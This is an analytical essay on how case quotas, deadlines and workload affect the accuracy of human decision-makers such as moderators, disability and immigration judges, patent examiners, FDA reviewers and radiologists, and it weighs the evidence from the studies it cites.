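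However, users choose which decisions to contest, and software makes many of the decisions without a person, so the 30% figure does not measure how often hurried moderators make mistakes. Platforms were also hard to compare until recently because their reports varied widely in format. The European Commission standardised the format from July 2025, and platforms published the first reports that use it in February 2026.

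Appeals also reveal few of the posts that moderators wrongly left up, although some European bodies now hear disputes about them. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content left up on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Even then, someone has to care enough about another person's post to file a complaint.

There is good evidence that many moderators work very fast and that platforms reverse many decisions, but neither fact shows that speed pushes moderators towards the easier option. A platform could test this by recording the time spent on each post and auditing random samples from busy and quiet shifts. If speed does have this effect, moderators should escalate less on busy shifts, and most of the drop should be in doubtful posts.

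### Where the model fails

The model predicts little drift when a reviewer fears one kind of blame far more than the other, because the work saved matters little by comparison. Suppose a moderator would lose their job for leaving up a threat that someone later carried out, so that *A* is 100 instead of 10. If rejecting takes one extra minute, the threshold rises only from 0.03 to 0.06 as *k* goes from 1 to 4.

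Time pressure can even push this moderator towards the decision that takes more work. With less time to read, the moderator is sure about fewer posts. A post that a careful reading would have shown to be harmless may still seem 10% likely to be a threat, and the moderator removes it because the threshold is 6%. Removals rise even though each one takes longer than leaving a post up. Predicting the direction of the drift requires knowing which mistake reviewers fear more, as well as which decision is quicker.

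Drift also weakens if reviewers have to fix their own mistakes. Suppose each false approval comes back to the same reviewer as three minutes of extra work. Those minutes become more valuable as the queue grows, so the penalty for a false approval grows too. In the original example, the threshold then rises only from 0.2 to 0.25 as *k* goes from 1 to 4, instead of from 0.25 to 0.5. With six minutes of extra work, it doesn't move. Making reviewers fix their own mistakes won't always prevent drift, since errors also return as work in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, but congestion still leads to less checking. Still, the example suggests that reviewers will drift more when another department handles appeals and complaints.

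A quota can also change which decision is attractive. A patent examiner near a deadline may send a hasty first rejection because it earns credit immediately and postpones the harder work.

The model's least realistic assumption may be that the reviewer already knows *p*. Reading the item is usually most of the work, and a reviewer who skips it has to rely on the average for that kind of item. A Cigna doctor who signs a batch of 50 refusals without opening the files in effect gives every claim the same *p*, which is how often the software is right when it flags a mismatch. Whatever the threshold, the doctor can't tell which of the 50 claims should have been paid.

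## Case quotas for disability and immigration judges

US disability judges and immigration judges have both worked under annual case quotas. Critics said the quotas pushed disability judges towards awarding benefits and immigration judges towards ordering people to leave the country, because those decisions were quicker. The evidence is stronger for the claim about immigration judges, though politics may explain that evidence better than haste does.

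### What a disability judge does

People reach a disability judge after a state office has refused their claim, usually twice. The judge reads the file, holds a hearing at which the claimant and sometimes medical or job experts testify, and then works through five questions:

1. Does the claimant already earn more than a set limit?
2. Is the impairment severe and long-lasting?
3. Is it on a list of conditions that qualify automatically?
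4. Could the claimant still do a past job?
5. Could the claimant do any other job in the national economy?

A disability judge can award benefits at the third question but has to go on to the fourth or fifth to refuse someone with a severe impairment. Judges rarely write the decision themselves. They give instructions to a decision writer, usually a lawyer or paralegal, then edit and sign the draft.

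In October 2007, the Social Security Administration's chief judge asked each judge to issue 500 to 700 "legally sufficient" decisions a year to reduce the backlog. Dismissals, such as those issued when a claimant doesn't turn up, also count. A judge who works about 2,000 hours a year would have between just under 3 and 4 hours for all the work on each case. A case that needs a second hearing still counts only once, so a judge who gathers more evidence gets no credit for the extra time.

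### How the agency chose 500

GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) examined the origin of the 500-case figure. Agency officials said the chief judge had consulted some regional managers and looked at data showing that most judges already decided at least 500 cases. The agency had no record of this analysis. GAO checked the old data and found that 34% of judges had reached 500 in fiscal 2005, 41% in 2006 and 43% in 2007. Those figures include judges who worked only part of the year, so perhaps half of the full-time judges were reaching 500.

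The agency kept its case quota the same as the average case file grew from 166 pages in fiscal 2008 to 940 in fiscal 2020. If a judge has 4 hours per case and spends half of that time reading, the time available per page fell from 43 seconds to less than 8. Judges can skip duplicates and routine forms, but some told GAO that a few sentences in hundreds of pages of medical notes can change the decision.

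Many judges still met the target. In fiscal 2019, 81% of fully available judges issued at least 500 decisions and dismissals, helped by the almost 700 decision writers the agency had hired over two years. The share fell to 18% in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted hearings. Some judges also made time by working evenings and weekends. GAO surveyed all 58 judges in six offices, and 38 of the 54 who replied had worked unpaid hours or given up leave in the previous year. If judges work longer hours, a quota doesn't have to reduce the time they spend on each case, although they may use that time less well when tired.

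In the same survey, 47 of the 54 judges said the target was too high, and 47 said the agency put too much emphasis on productivity. One judge felt forced to "cut corners". However, 34 thought the emphasis on quality was about right. Six offices cannot represent the whole country, and judges have an interest in a lower target. GAO's report shows that judges felt pressed for time, but not whether this changed their decisions, because GAO did not compare hurried decisions with unhurried ones.

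The agency also set targets for decision writers, raising their minimum output from 70% of the national average in fiscal 2017 to 95% in fiscal 2019. Judges in seven of GAO's 13 discussion groups said they often received drafts with mistakes or missing sections, which could take hours to fix, so rushing writers can create more work for judges.

The agency rarely punished judges for low output. From fiscal 2008 through 2020, it reprimanded 48 judges over productivity and removed two of them. Judges worried more about losing permission to work from home, a penalty that a new union agreement largely eliminated in October 2022. By August 2024, according to GAO, most judges had missed the target for several years because too few cases were coming in, and the agency no longer held them to it. But officials still considered the target of 500 to 700 reasonable and saw no need to reassess it.

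### "Paying down the backlog"

In 2013, the judges' union sued Social Security over case quotas, alleging that judges sometimes clear cases faster by awarding benefits they might otherwise deny, according to BenefitsPRO's *Judges sue Social Security over case quotas* (2013). That June, current and former judges made similar claims to Congress. Larry Butler, a judge in Florida, called the practice "paying down the backlog", the Associated Press reported. But the union's president, Randall Frye, said he had never awarded benefits to save time and couldn't name a judge who had, according to a Courthouse News column. His answer is weak evidence against the claim, since few judges would admit to the practice.

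Awarding benefits can take less time than denying them. A judge can sometimes grant benefits from the file, without a hearing. And since claimants don't challenge awards in court, the judge has less need to write reasoning that will withstand an appeal.

In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (Posner, 2015), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled against the judges' union. Posner assumed for the sake of argument that the target was a quota, and noted evidence that judges who decide the most cases also award benefits more often. But he reasoned that the agency wanted faster decisions, not more awards, and that the law protecting judges' independence does not cover the side effects of a genuine production quota. He compared the judges to a worker who bones chickens on a conveyor belt. If the belt speeds up, the worker leaves more bone in the meat, but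 nobody would say the worker had lost independence. The case ended before trial, so the court never tested whether the quota had changed decisions.

The link between high output and frequent awards could arise without time pressure if awards take less time than denials. Suppose an award takes 3 hours and a denial takes 5. In 2,000 hours, a judge who awards benefits in 70% of cases can decide about 556 cases, while one who awards them in 40% can decide about 476. Measuring the effect of pressure requires following the same judges as their workload changes.

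### When a colleague retires

In *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*, Shumway and Wilson (2022) studied what happened when a disability judge retired and the remaining judges took on more work. The remaining judges' output rose by 5% for six months. If they worked the same hours, a judge who had been spending 4 hours on each case would have had about 11 minutes less for each one.

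Holding the mix of cases fixed, Shumway and Wilson found that the share of decisions in the claimant's favour fell by 1%, whereas the union had alleged a rise. They estimate that 16,600 people missed out on benefits they would otherwise have received.

One possible reason is that the claimant must prove the disability, so a judge who reads less of a 940-page file may miss the page that supports the claim. Decision writers also do most of the extra writing that a refusal requires, so refusing may take the judge less time than the lawsuit implied.

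The study has limits as a test of quotas. A 5% rise for six months is mild, and a judge 100 cases short of a target might behave differently. A retirement also removes a colleague whose habits may have influenced the others. The result doesn't show whether the additional refusals were mistakes. Still, the study is better evidence than the judges' testimony or the correlation Posner cited, and it doesn't support the idea that busier judges award more benefits.

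### Why awards became less common

Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023), in *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment*, studied 4.1 million decisions made from 2007 to 2015. The share of claimants who won at this stage fell by 22 percentage points while the target was in force. The number of decisions per judge stayed fairly constant, so a change in speed is unlikely to explain the fall. If the target did push judges towards awards, other factors had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

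Hoynes and colleagues could attribute 6.2 to 8.0 points of the fall, or 28 to 36% of it, to new judges, training and other changes in policy:

- New judges were stricter than those already in post in 2007. Judges hired in 2008 had an award rate 3.4 points lower, and those hired in 2015 had one 13.9 points lower.
- New training reduced the award rate of the older judges by 2.1 points.
- The agency examined the past decisions of some judges with unusual records, about 99 cases each on average. Their award rates fell by 4.5 points.
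- Offices where more judges decided cases from the file alone awarded benefits more often, and this practice declined after 2010.

The last finding fits the claim that quick decisions tend to be awards, but offices with many strong cases would also have more cases they could decide without a hearing.

Changes in the mix of cases and in unemployment explained little, so roughly two thirds of the fall remains unexplained. Publicity may have contributed. In 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* profiled a judge who awarded benefits in nearly every case, and a congressional hearing followed. In terms of the effort-cost model, judges may have begun to expect a larger penalty for a wrong award, but Hoynes and colleagues did not measure this.

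It is also unclear whether the stricter decisions were more accurate. Hoynes and colleagues estimate that about 43% of the people who lost benefits because of the changes did some paid work four years later. The rest did not, either because they were unable to work or couldn't find a job.

### The 2018 quota for immigration judges

In October 2018, the Justice Department introduced a tougher quota for immigration judges. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, to earn a satisfactory rating a judge had to complete at least 700 cases a year, have the appeals board send back fewer than 15% of decisions, and meet at least half of six deadline targets. The department dropped the quota in October 2021.

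In *How the Trump Administration's Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging*, Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues (2024) measured the policy's effect on 335 judges who heard cases both in the year before it began and in the year after. They matched each later decision with earlier ones by the same judge, in the same place, in cases with the same recorded features, such as the person's nationality and whether they had a lawyer. They then compared how often the judges ordered removal (deportation) in the two years.

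| Removal orders | Year before | Year after | Raw change | Estimated effect after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person absent, share of hearings | 13.4% | 18.3% | +4.9 points | about +1 point |
| Person lost on the merits, share of cases | 30.7% | 38.8% | +8.1 points | +2.2 points |

Changes in the kinds of cases judges heard probably account for much of the raw rise. The estimated effect is smaller, but in the first year it still amounts to about 5,000 more removal orders against people absent from their hearings and nearly 7,000 more on the merits.

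Ordering an absent person's removal is quick, and it carries little risk under the 15% limit on returned decisions because the person can't appeal the order directly and can only ask the judge to cancel it on narrow grounds. In cases decided on the merits, judges may have expected the appeals board to uphold a removal order more readily than a decision to let someone stay, since the Trump administration had chosen most of the board's members. The limit could therefore have given judges another reason to order removal, even though it looks like a safeguard for quality.

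However, the quota shortened the time per case and also threatened the jobs of judges whose employer clearly wanted more deportations. Blasingame and colleagues estimate that Democratic judges became 3.6 points more likely to order removal on the merits, while Republican judges showed no clear change. Haste alone would probably have affected Republican judges too, since they had the same target. The pattern better fits Blasingame and colleagues' interpretation that judges adjusted their decisions to please their superiors.

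The quota took effect for all the judges on the same day, so the study had no comparison group. Its estimates could therefore include the effects of anything else that changed around that time. However, the rise also appeared when Blasingame and colleagues compared only the two months before and after the start date, and the same method gave smaller changes at other dates. The policy therefore probably altered decisions, but these results don't separate the effect of the demand for speed from that of the threat of dismissal. Comparing judges who had been completing far fewer than 700 cases with those already above 700 would help separate these effects, since only the first group had to speed up. The study instead mainly compares judges by party, sex, ethnicity and earlier career.

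Nor does the study show which of the additional orders were wrong.

### Targets for whole courts

The next targets apply to courts instead of individual judges. In the memo *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures*, Owen (2025), the acting head of the immigration courts, asks each court to complete 95% of ordinary removal cases within 60 days if the person is in detention and within a year if not. Owen also asks courts to finish 95% of merits hearings on the first scheduled date.

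That last target discourages postponement, often the easiest decision for a judge who is short of time. This may disadvantage asylum seekers. They have to prove a well-founded fear of persecution, so those who still lack a lawyer or a document on the day of the hearing are likely to lose if the judge goes ahead.

Owen wrote that the agency was not bringing back individual quotas "at the present time", and argued that critics had been wrong to call 700 cases unrealistic. In fiscal 2024, when no such quota applied, 735 judges completed 704,514 cases, an average of about 958 each. The average for full-time judges was probably higher, because the 735 included supervisors who heard few cases.

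The figure shows that 700 completions is attainable, but not that a judge can give 700 contested cases a proper hearing. Many completions take little time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Immigration Court Data* (2026), judges made 767,398 initial decisions in fiscal 2025. About 40% were removal orders against people who did not appear in court, and another 27% were dismissals or terminations. The remaining third included all the asylum claims that judges decided on the merits. If the mix was similar in fiscal 2024, about 320 of the average judge's 958 completions were in that remaining third.

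A quota can do harm even if the average judge exceeds it. A judge whose respondents often fail to appear can easily complete 700 cases, while one with mostly contested asylum cases may have to cut hearings short.

### Asylum decisions in 2026

Immigration judges granted 5.5% of the asylum claims they decided in June 2026 and denied 94.1%, according to *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) by TRAC, a research group that analyses government records. The other 0.4% received another form of protection. The grant rate had been over 50% earlier in President Biden's term and 32% at its end.

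These rates exclude claims that ended without a ruling. The Congressional Research Service gives a grant rate of 12% for fiscal 2025, but that figure includes claims that were abandoned, withdrawn or never decided by a judge. Counting only grants and denials, the rate that year was about 28%. The official 12% and TRAC's 5.5% therefore understate how far the grant rate has fallen.

The new targets alone cannot explain the fall, because much of it came before September 2025. It began under Biden, after individual quotas had ended. The memo also applies only to new cases and to those that courts reopen or receive back from the appeals board. Because the backlog is so large, many of the claims that judges decided in June 2026 were probably too old to fall under the one-year target.

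The judges also changed. TRAC counts 279 who were fired or resigned in fiscal 2025 and 2026, equal to 38% of the number serving at the end of fiscal 2024. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 322 had served before President Trump returned to office. If the new judges are stricter, the grant rate would fall even if nobody worked faster.

Judges who stayed also became stricter, so replacement doesn't fully explain the change. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. They may have been responding to new policies, different kinds of cases or the dismissal of their colleagues. Owen's memo reminded judges that the agency continually monitors their performance, so they may still face individual pressure without an individual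 quota.

It is also unclear whether each judge is working faster. Asylum decisions rose from about 8,800 a month in late 2025 to more than 14,000 in June 2026, but the courts were also hiring. To see the targets' effect more clearly, researchers could compare similar claims filed shortly before and after the memo took effect on 12 September 2025, and decided by the same judges in the same months. The law and the judges' fear of dismissal would be the same for both groups, but only the later claims would count towards the one-year target.

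## Deadlines and end-of-period rushes

A quota sets a deadline as well as a number. An immigration judge with a target of 700 cases a year can leave most of them to the last few months and still meet the target. US patent examiners have much less room to delay because the patent office checks their output every two weeks. Even so, they used to complete nearly half of their first decisions on the last day of the two-week period.

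In *Procrastination in the Workplace*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016; later journal version 2020) measured deadline bunching, in which completed decisions pile up just before a quota period or deadline ends. Of 1.74 million first decisions from 2001 to 2012, 48.3% came on the last day of a period of ten working days, compared with the roughly 10% expected if decisions were evenly spaced.

### Why decisions pile up

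Frakes and Wasserman attribute the rush mainly to procrastination. In their account, work feels more unpleasant today than the same work would next week, so examiners put it off until the deadline forces them to rush. The rush is less extreme than the 48.3% figure suggests, because at 19 hours per application an examiner gets through about four in two weeks and would make about two first decisions on a typical last day. The records also show only when examiners finished, not when they did the work.

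Three other explanations for the pile of decisions at the end of each period fit the evidence less well. Examiners filed more than half of their decisions earlier in the period, which suggests that they were not working steadily and filing everything at once. The peaks were also higher at the end of each quarter, when examiners could make up for missed targets. Supervisors signing junior examiners' work in batches does not fully explain the pile, because examiners who could sign their own first decisions still completed 44% of them on the last day. If examiners who had met their target were holding finished work back to get a head start on the next one, many decisions should have appeared early in each period, but that was the quietest time.

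Examiners may have left the difficult applications for last, and this is harder to rule out. Frakes and Wasserman's best evidence against it is a natural experiment. From 2006, the office let growing numbers of experienced examiners work from home at least four days a week, starting at different times. As soon as examiners switched, the share of their first decisions completed on the last day rose by 7 percentage points compared with colleagues whose arrangements had not changed. Working from home reduces supervision but doesn't make applications harder, so it should increase procrastination but not the tendency to leave difficult applications for last. The effect faded after several years.

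Examiners working from home might also cluster their work to free up whole days. Frakes and Wasserman reply that they would not have to cluster it on the last day. But examiners who take their free days first have to do the work at the end, so the experiment is better evidence that supervision matters than of why examiners delay.

### Why haste led to rejections

Cutting patent examiners' hours leads them to grant more patents, but the last-day rush led them to allow fewer applications at the first decision. The same examiner's allowance rate was about 10 percentage points lower on the last day than on other days. Since examiners allowed 11.4% of applications at the first decision overall, this implies rates of roughly 6% on the last day and 16% on other days.

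An allowance is final, and a bad one can hurt the examiner's appraisal, but an examiner can correct a hasty first rejection in the next round. For example, an examiner might reject an invention as not new by citing a scientific article that plainly doesn't describe it, then examine the application properly after the applicant points out the error. Frakes and Wasserman call these "shotgun" rejections. Examiners made them even though an immediate allowance would also have earned them credit for closing the case.

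This also explains the contrast with promotions. An examiner who is short of time on a single Monday can usually make up the missed search later, but one with a smaller time budget can't, because they are short of time in every round.

The later decisions fit this account. Examiners eventually allowed 71% of all applications, and the rate was only 1.8 points lower for those with a last-day first decision. Among applications granted in the United States, those with a last-day first decision were only 0.6 points less likely to have been allowed by both the European and Japanese offices. The main drawback was a delay of about 50 days per application. Examiners also had to issue a second non-final rejection slightly more often. They earned no credit for it, and it was in effect an admission that their first one was incomplete.

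Frakes and Wasserman estimate that this delay may have caused as much as 17% of the growth in the patent backlog. They divide about 12 million extra days a year by the average length of a case, about 1,128 days, to get 11,000 fewer applications processed. The true effect is probably much smaller, because an application spends most of its time waiting, often for the applicant's reply, and a 50-day delay takes up far less than 50 days of an examiner's time.

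### Paying examiners to finish sooner

In 2011, the patent office kept the two-week quota but began to base a fifth of each examiner's rating on the average number of days they took to act on applications. Examiners who hit the targets could earn a quarterly bonus of 0.25 to 0.75% of their annual salary, and up to another 1% for doing so four quarters in a row.

*Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) compares the three years before the reform with the three years after it. These figures are for examiners at grade GS-14, who sign their own decisions. The last row combines patents that only the American office granted with applications that only the European office allowed.

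| | 2008–2010, last day | 2008–2010, other days | 2012–2014, last day | 2012–2014, other days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first decisions | 41.5% | 58.5% | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Allowances at first decision | 5.0% | 23.4% | 18.1% | 18.2% |
| Allowances in the end | 73.8% | 78.2% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| Days from first decision to end of case | 333 | 252 | 262 | 240 |
| Disagreement with the European office | 32.8% | 31.9% | 28.6% | 28.8% |

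The share of last-day decisions fell by about half, mostly within a few months of the scheme's start, and the gap in first-decision allowances disappeared. The extra delay after a last-day decision shrank from 81 days to 22. Accuracy, as measured by agreement with the European office, did not fall.

The table also suggests that examiners had been sorting applications by difficulty more than Frakes and Wasserman believe. If rushing alone had lowered the allowance rate on the last day, ending the rush should have raised the overall rate to about 23%, the rate on the other days. It rose only from 15.8% to 18.2%, about a third of the way, and the rate on the other days fell. One would expect this if examiners had previously done the easy allowances first. Before the reform, the allowance rate also declined almost steadily from the first day of the period, well before any last-minute rush.

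Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners left applications with broader claims until later. Adjusting for the number and length of claims barely changed the pattern, so they conclude that this sorting played a small part. But these are crude measures of a decision's difficulty. Other changes between the two periods could also have affected the allowance rate, so the one-third figure is only a rough estimate.

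A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about accuracy. Frakes and Wasserman therefore compared GS-14 examiners with those at GS-11 and below, who get credit only once a supervisor signs their work. Junior examiners have less control over when they get credit, so daily rewards should affect them less. The study left out GS-12 and GS-13 examiners because the reform also changed when they received credit.

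The two groups had followed similar trends before 2011. Afterwards, GS-14 examiners' first-decision allowances rose and their cases became shorter relative to junior examiners' cases, while the difference in error rates did not change. The comparison shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because the reform affected junior examiners too. If it had made both groups equally careless, the difference in error rates would not have changed. Only about a quarter of the applications had a European decision to check against. Still, cases shortened most in the units that had bunched most before 2011, which makes it more likely that the reform was the cause.

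### Drug approvals near official deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within a set time. In 2008, that was ten months, or six for priority drugs. No law requires the FDA to meet the deadline, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

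In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the FDA said it could not reproduce their numbers. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five safety warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15% later left the market or received a "black box" warning of severe risk, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

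Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The dispute over a handful of records mattered because if corrected approval dates had moved just three of the 13 drugs into the other group, the rates would have been about 12% and 6%, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance.

A bigger difficulty is that drugs approved at the last minute may differ from the rest. Reviewers can approve a clearly safe drug early, while a doubtful one is likely to take all the available time. The doubtful drugs could have more problems later even if nobody rushed the reviews. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter counted only 88 of 314 drugs, so the two sides probably defined "near the deadline" differently.

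*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions pile up before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli disputed the analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also challenged the 2008 study.

In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) looked for early predictors of safety problems after approval. Drugs that had priority review or carried a boxed warning from the start were more likely to have such problems, but other easily quantified information from the FDA's reviews generally did not predict them. They concluded that reviewers might not have been able to foresee these problems. If so, more time would not have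 helped. But hurried reviewers may be most likely to miss details that are hard to quantify, so the study doesn't rule out harm from haste.

Researchers outside this dispute also found a link with deadlines. A team led by Joseph Ross of Yale followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and 32% had a later safety event, Drug Discovery & Development reported. Approval near a deadline was one of the features associated with more events, according to Patient Care Online. Nearly half of the events were safety communications, which the 2008 study had not counted. The association therefore seems fairly solid, but it could arise because drugs that are harder to evaluate take longer to review, rather than because reviewers hurry.

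### The December surge

Calendar dates allow a cleaner test, since a drug doesn't become harder to judge as Christmas approaches. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers approvals in the United States from 1980 to 2016 and in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea from 1980 to 2014. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8.5% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

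Cohen and colleagues know of no regulator with a formal year-end target, and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. They think reviewers simply want to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more adverse event reports than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, although the US result was only borderline statistically significant. In years when December had a larger share of approvals, drugs approved that month also had more reports on average.

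Cohen and colleagues found that December drugs were no more novel than others and had not spent unusually long under review. The US result held after adjusting for market size and priority status. US drugs whose official deadline fell in December had no more reports than others, which suggests that companies were not timing risky applications to fall due then. These checks separate the effect of rushed review from that of a different mix of drugs better than the deadline studies do, though they can't account for everything a reviewer knows about a drug.

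The measure of harm is weaker. Popular drugs attract more reports, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this. The US reports also begin in 2004, long after many of the drugs were approved.

An FDA spokesperson replied that approvals had become much more evenly spread over the year. December accounted for almost 40% of approvals from the 1980s until the 1992 fee law, the spokesperson said, but by 2020 its share was about 12% for drugs with no previously approved form. The reply appears in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* (2020), whose headline greatly overstates the study's 20% figure. December's 12% is still above an even monthly share of about 8%. Because Cohen and colleagues compared drugs approved in the same year, the change over time cannot by itself explain the additional reports. The FDA's objection matters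 more if those reports come mainly from drugs approved before 1992.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that haste favours approval because the public notices new drugs at once, while harm can take years to appear. Companies and patients also protest against rejections. But the study has no dates for rejections. If reviewers finish twice as many cases in December, approvals will double even if their threshold stays the same. The extra adverse events could then come from lower sensitivity, or from approving a drug at the wrong dose or without a warning it needed.

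The study estimates 1,400 to 9,000 additional deaths a year. The lower figure assumes 77 drugs approved each December, 20% more reports per drug than the usual 1,200, and a death in 7.6% of reports. The estimate is very rough because it assumes that the drug caused every reported death and leaves out patients the drugs helped.

### Re-reviewing rushed approvals

Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank" for drugs approved at the end of a year or month or just before a long holiday. Regulators would evaluate these drugs again after the rush, for example in early January, before companies could sell them. In a 2016 study, Frakes and Wasserman similarly suggested additional scrutiny for a share of last-day patent decisions.

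The amount of re-review work depends heavily on which dates are included. About 42% of US drug approvals come in the last third of the month, so re-reviewing all of them would be a large job, while 15% come in December. Reviewers who spend January re-reviewing drugs approved in December also have less time for new applications, which could cause another rush later.

Cohen and colleagues also propose capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months. In a typical US year the cap would change nothing, because December's approvals are just under twice the average for other months. In the other countries taken together, the cap would delay about a third of December's approvals.

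A regulator could start with a small trial in which new reviewers re-examine randomly chosen drugs approved in December and in quieter months, without knowing the approval dates. If the reviewers changed the dose, the warnings or the decision itself more often for December drugs, that would be much stronger evidence of rushed review than counts of adverse events.

The patent office's reform gave examiners a reason not to leave work to the last day, which avoided the need for a second review. Drug regulators would find this reform harder to copy, because no formal quota or deadline explains their December surge. Rewards for faster decisions could also increase the pressure to approve.

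## Reading speed and daily volume in radiology

A hospital can check a radiologist's work the next morning by having a colleague read the same scan. Researchers have used such checks to test whether radiologists make more mistakes when they read faster or have more scans to read in a day. In a small experiment, radiologists made many more mistakes when they read faster. Large studies of records found more errors on busy shifts, but much of that difference comes from how the studies compared shifts.

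### Worklists, misses and second readings

Radiologists read scans from a queue called a worklist. At some hospitals they read scans in order of arrival, at others urgent scans are moved up, and sometimes radiologists choose their own order. For each scan, they look through the images, then dictate and sign a report for the doctor who ordered the scan. A CT scan, which uses X-rays to make cross-sections of the body, can contain hundreds of images. A radiologist who read 34 scans of 680 images each in a seven-hour day would have about 1.1 seconds per image, even without breaks or phone calls.

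In *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019) distinguish misses, where the radiologist doesn't notice a visible abnormality, from interpretation errors, where the radiologist notices it but misjudges its meaning. Of the 254 errors they collected at one academic hospital, 75% were misses. One cause of misses is ending the search too soon. In *Satisfaction of search* (2026), people had 30 seconds to find semi-transparent faces hidden in pictures of forests. They found faint faces less often when the picture also contained an obvious one, largely because they stopped looking after the first find, and trained radiologists did the same.

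Many scans routinely get a second reading. For example, a teleradiology company, which reads scans remotely, may send a preliminary report that a hospital radiologist later checks. Some hospitals also have radiologists score a random sample of colleagues' reports. These checks include scans that the first reader called normal, so they can reveal missed findings, which appeals seldom do.

A major discrepancy is a disagreement between two readings serious enough to affect the patient's care. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (2026) notes, in a passage on human radiology, that a disagreement is not necessarily an error, because the second reader may be wrong. The large studies described below therefore had groups of radiologists review disputed readings.

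Second readings catch only a small share of errors. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, found recorded errors in 0.24% of scans, while the earlier research they cite puts major errors at 2 to 6%. Comparing error rates on busy and quiet days is fair only if second readings catch about the same share of errors on both.

### Reading at twice the normal speed

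In 2015, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues published an experiment with five fully qualified radiologists. They measured how long each one normally took to report a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at that speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed.

The radiologists had major misses in 6 of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. That is 17 more per 100 scans, about twice the increase that the drift-diffusion examples gave for halving the time. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 30 more, and even that range depends on every reading being independent. With only five radiologists, the individual results are weak evidence. Four did worse at double speed, but at least four would do worse about 19% of the time if speed made no difference.

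The high miss rate at normal speed suggests that the scans were harder than routine ones or the checking was stricter. In a 2015 interview, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study with a mix of scans closer to the average workload (*Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*). Radiologists at work can also adapt in ways the experiment didn't allow. For example, they might put a complex case aside until they are less tired (*The tradeoff dilemma*, Applied Radiology).

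Time pressure may also change a radiologist's threshold for reporting an abnormality. In an earlier experiment by Edwards and colleagues, fourteen radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds. Nearly all could read the images in half their usual time, although they said they could not sustain that pace. They also raised fewer false alarms under pressure. A higher threshold would explain the drop in false alarms, but it would also make them miss more abnormalities.

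### Why busy shifts contain more errors

The largest study of workload, *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (Hanna and colleagues, 2018), covers 2,922,377 examinations that a teleradiology company read in 2015. Hanna and colleagues counted 4,294 major discrepancies, or 0.15% of examinations. A second radiologist or the company's quality checks found each discrepancy, and a committee confirmed it. Radiologists read an average of 119 examinations on shifts with a major discrepancy, compared with 68 on all shifts.

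A higher average volume on shifts with errors doesn't by itself show that heavy workloads cause errors, because a shift with more scans also offers more chances to make one. Suppose half of all shifts have 30 scans and half have 90, and every scan carries the same small risk of error regardless of workload. The average shift has 60 scans, but three quarters of the errors will fall on the busy shifts, so the average shift with an error will have about 75.

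If every scan carried the same risk of error, shifts with an error would average about *m* + *s*²/*m* scans, where *m* is the mean number of scans per shift and *s* is the standard deviation. The table applies this formula to data from Hanna and colleagues and from an earlier study by Ivanovic's group, *Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues, 2023). That study covers 654 erroneous reports on scans of the brain, head, neck and spine at an academic hospital.

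| Study | Scans per shift, comparison group | Scans per shift with an error | Expected if every scan were equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | 67.6 (all shifts) | 119.0 | about 121 |
| Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) | 34.1 (shifts without a recorded error) | 46.6 | about 44 |

Equal risk per scan explains the whole difference in the first study and most of it in the second. Workload could still matter, because a shift spent on simple X-rays will have a high volume and a low risk per scan, which could hide a harmful effect of workload on more difficult scans.

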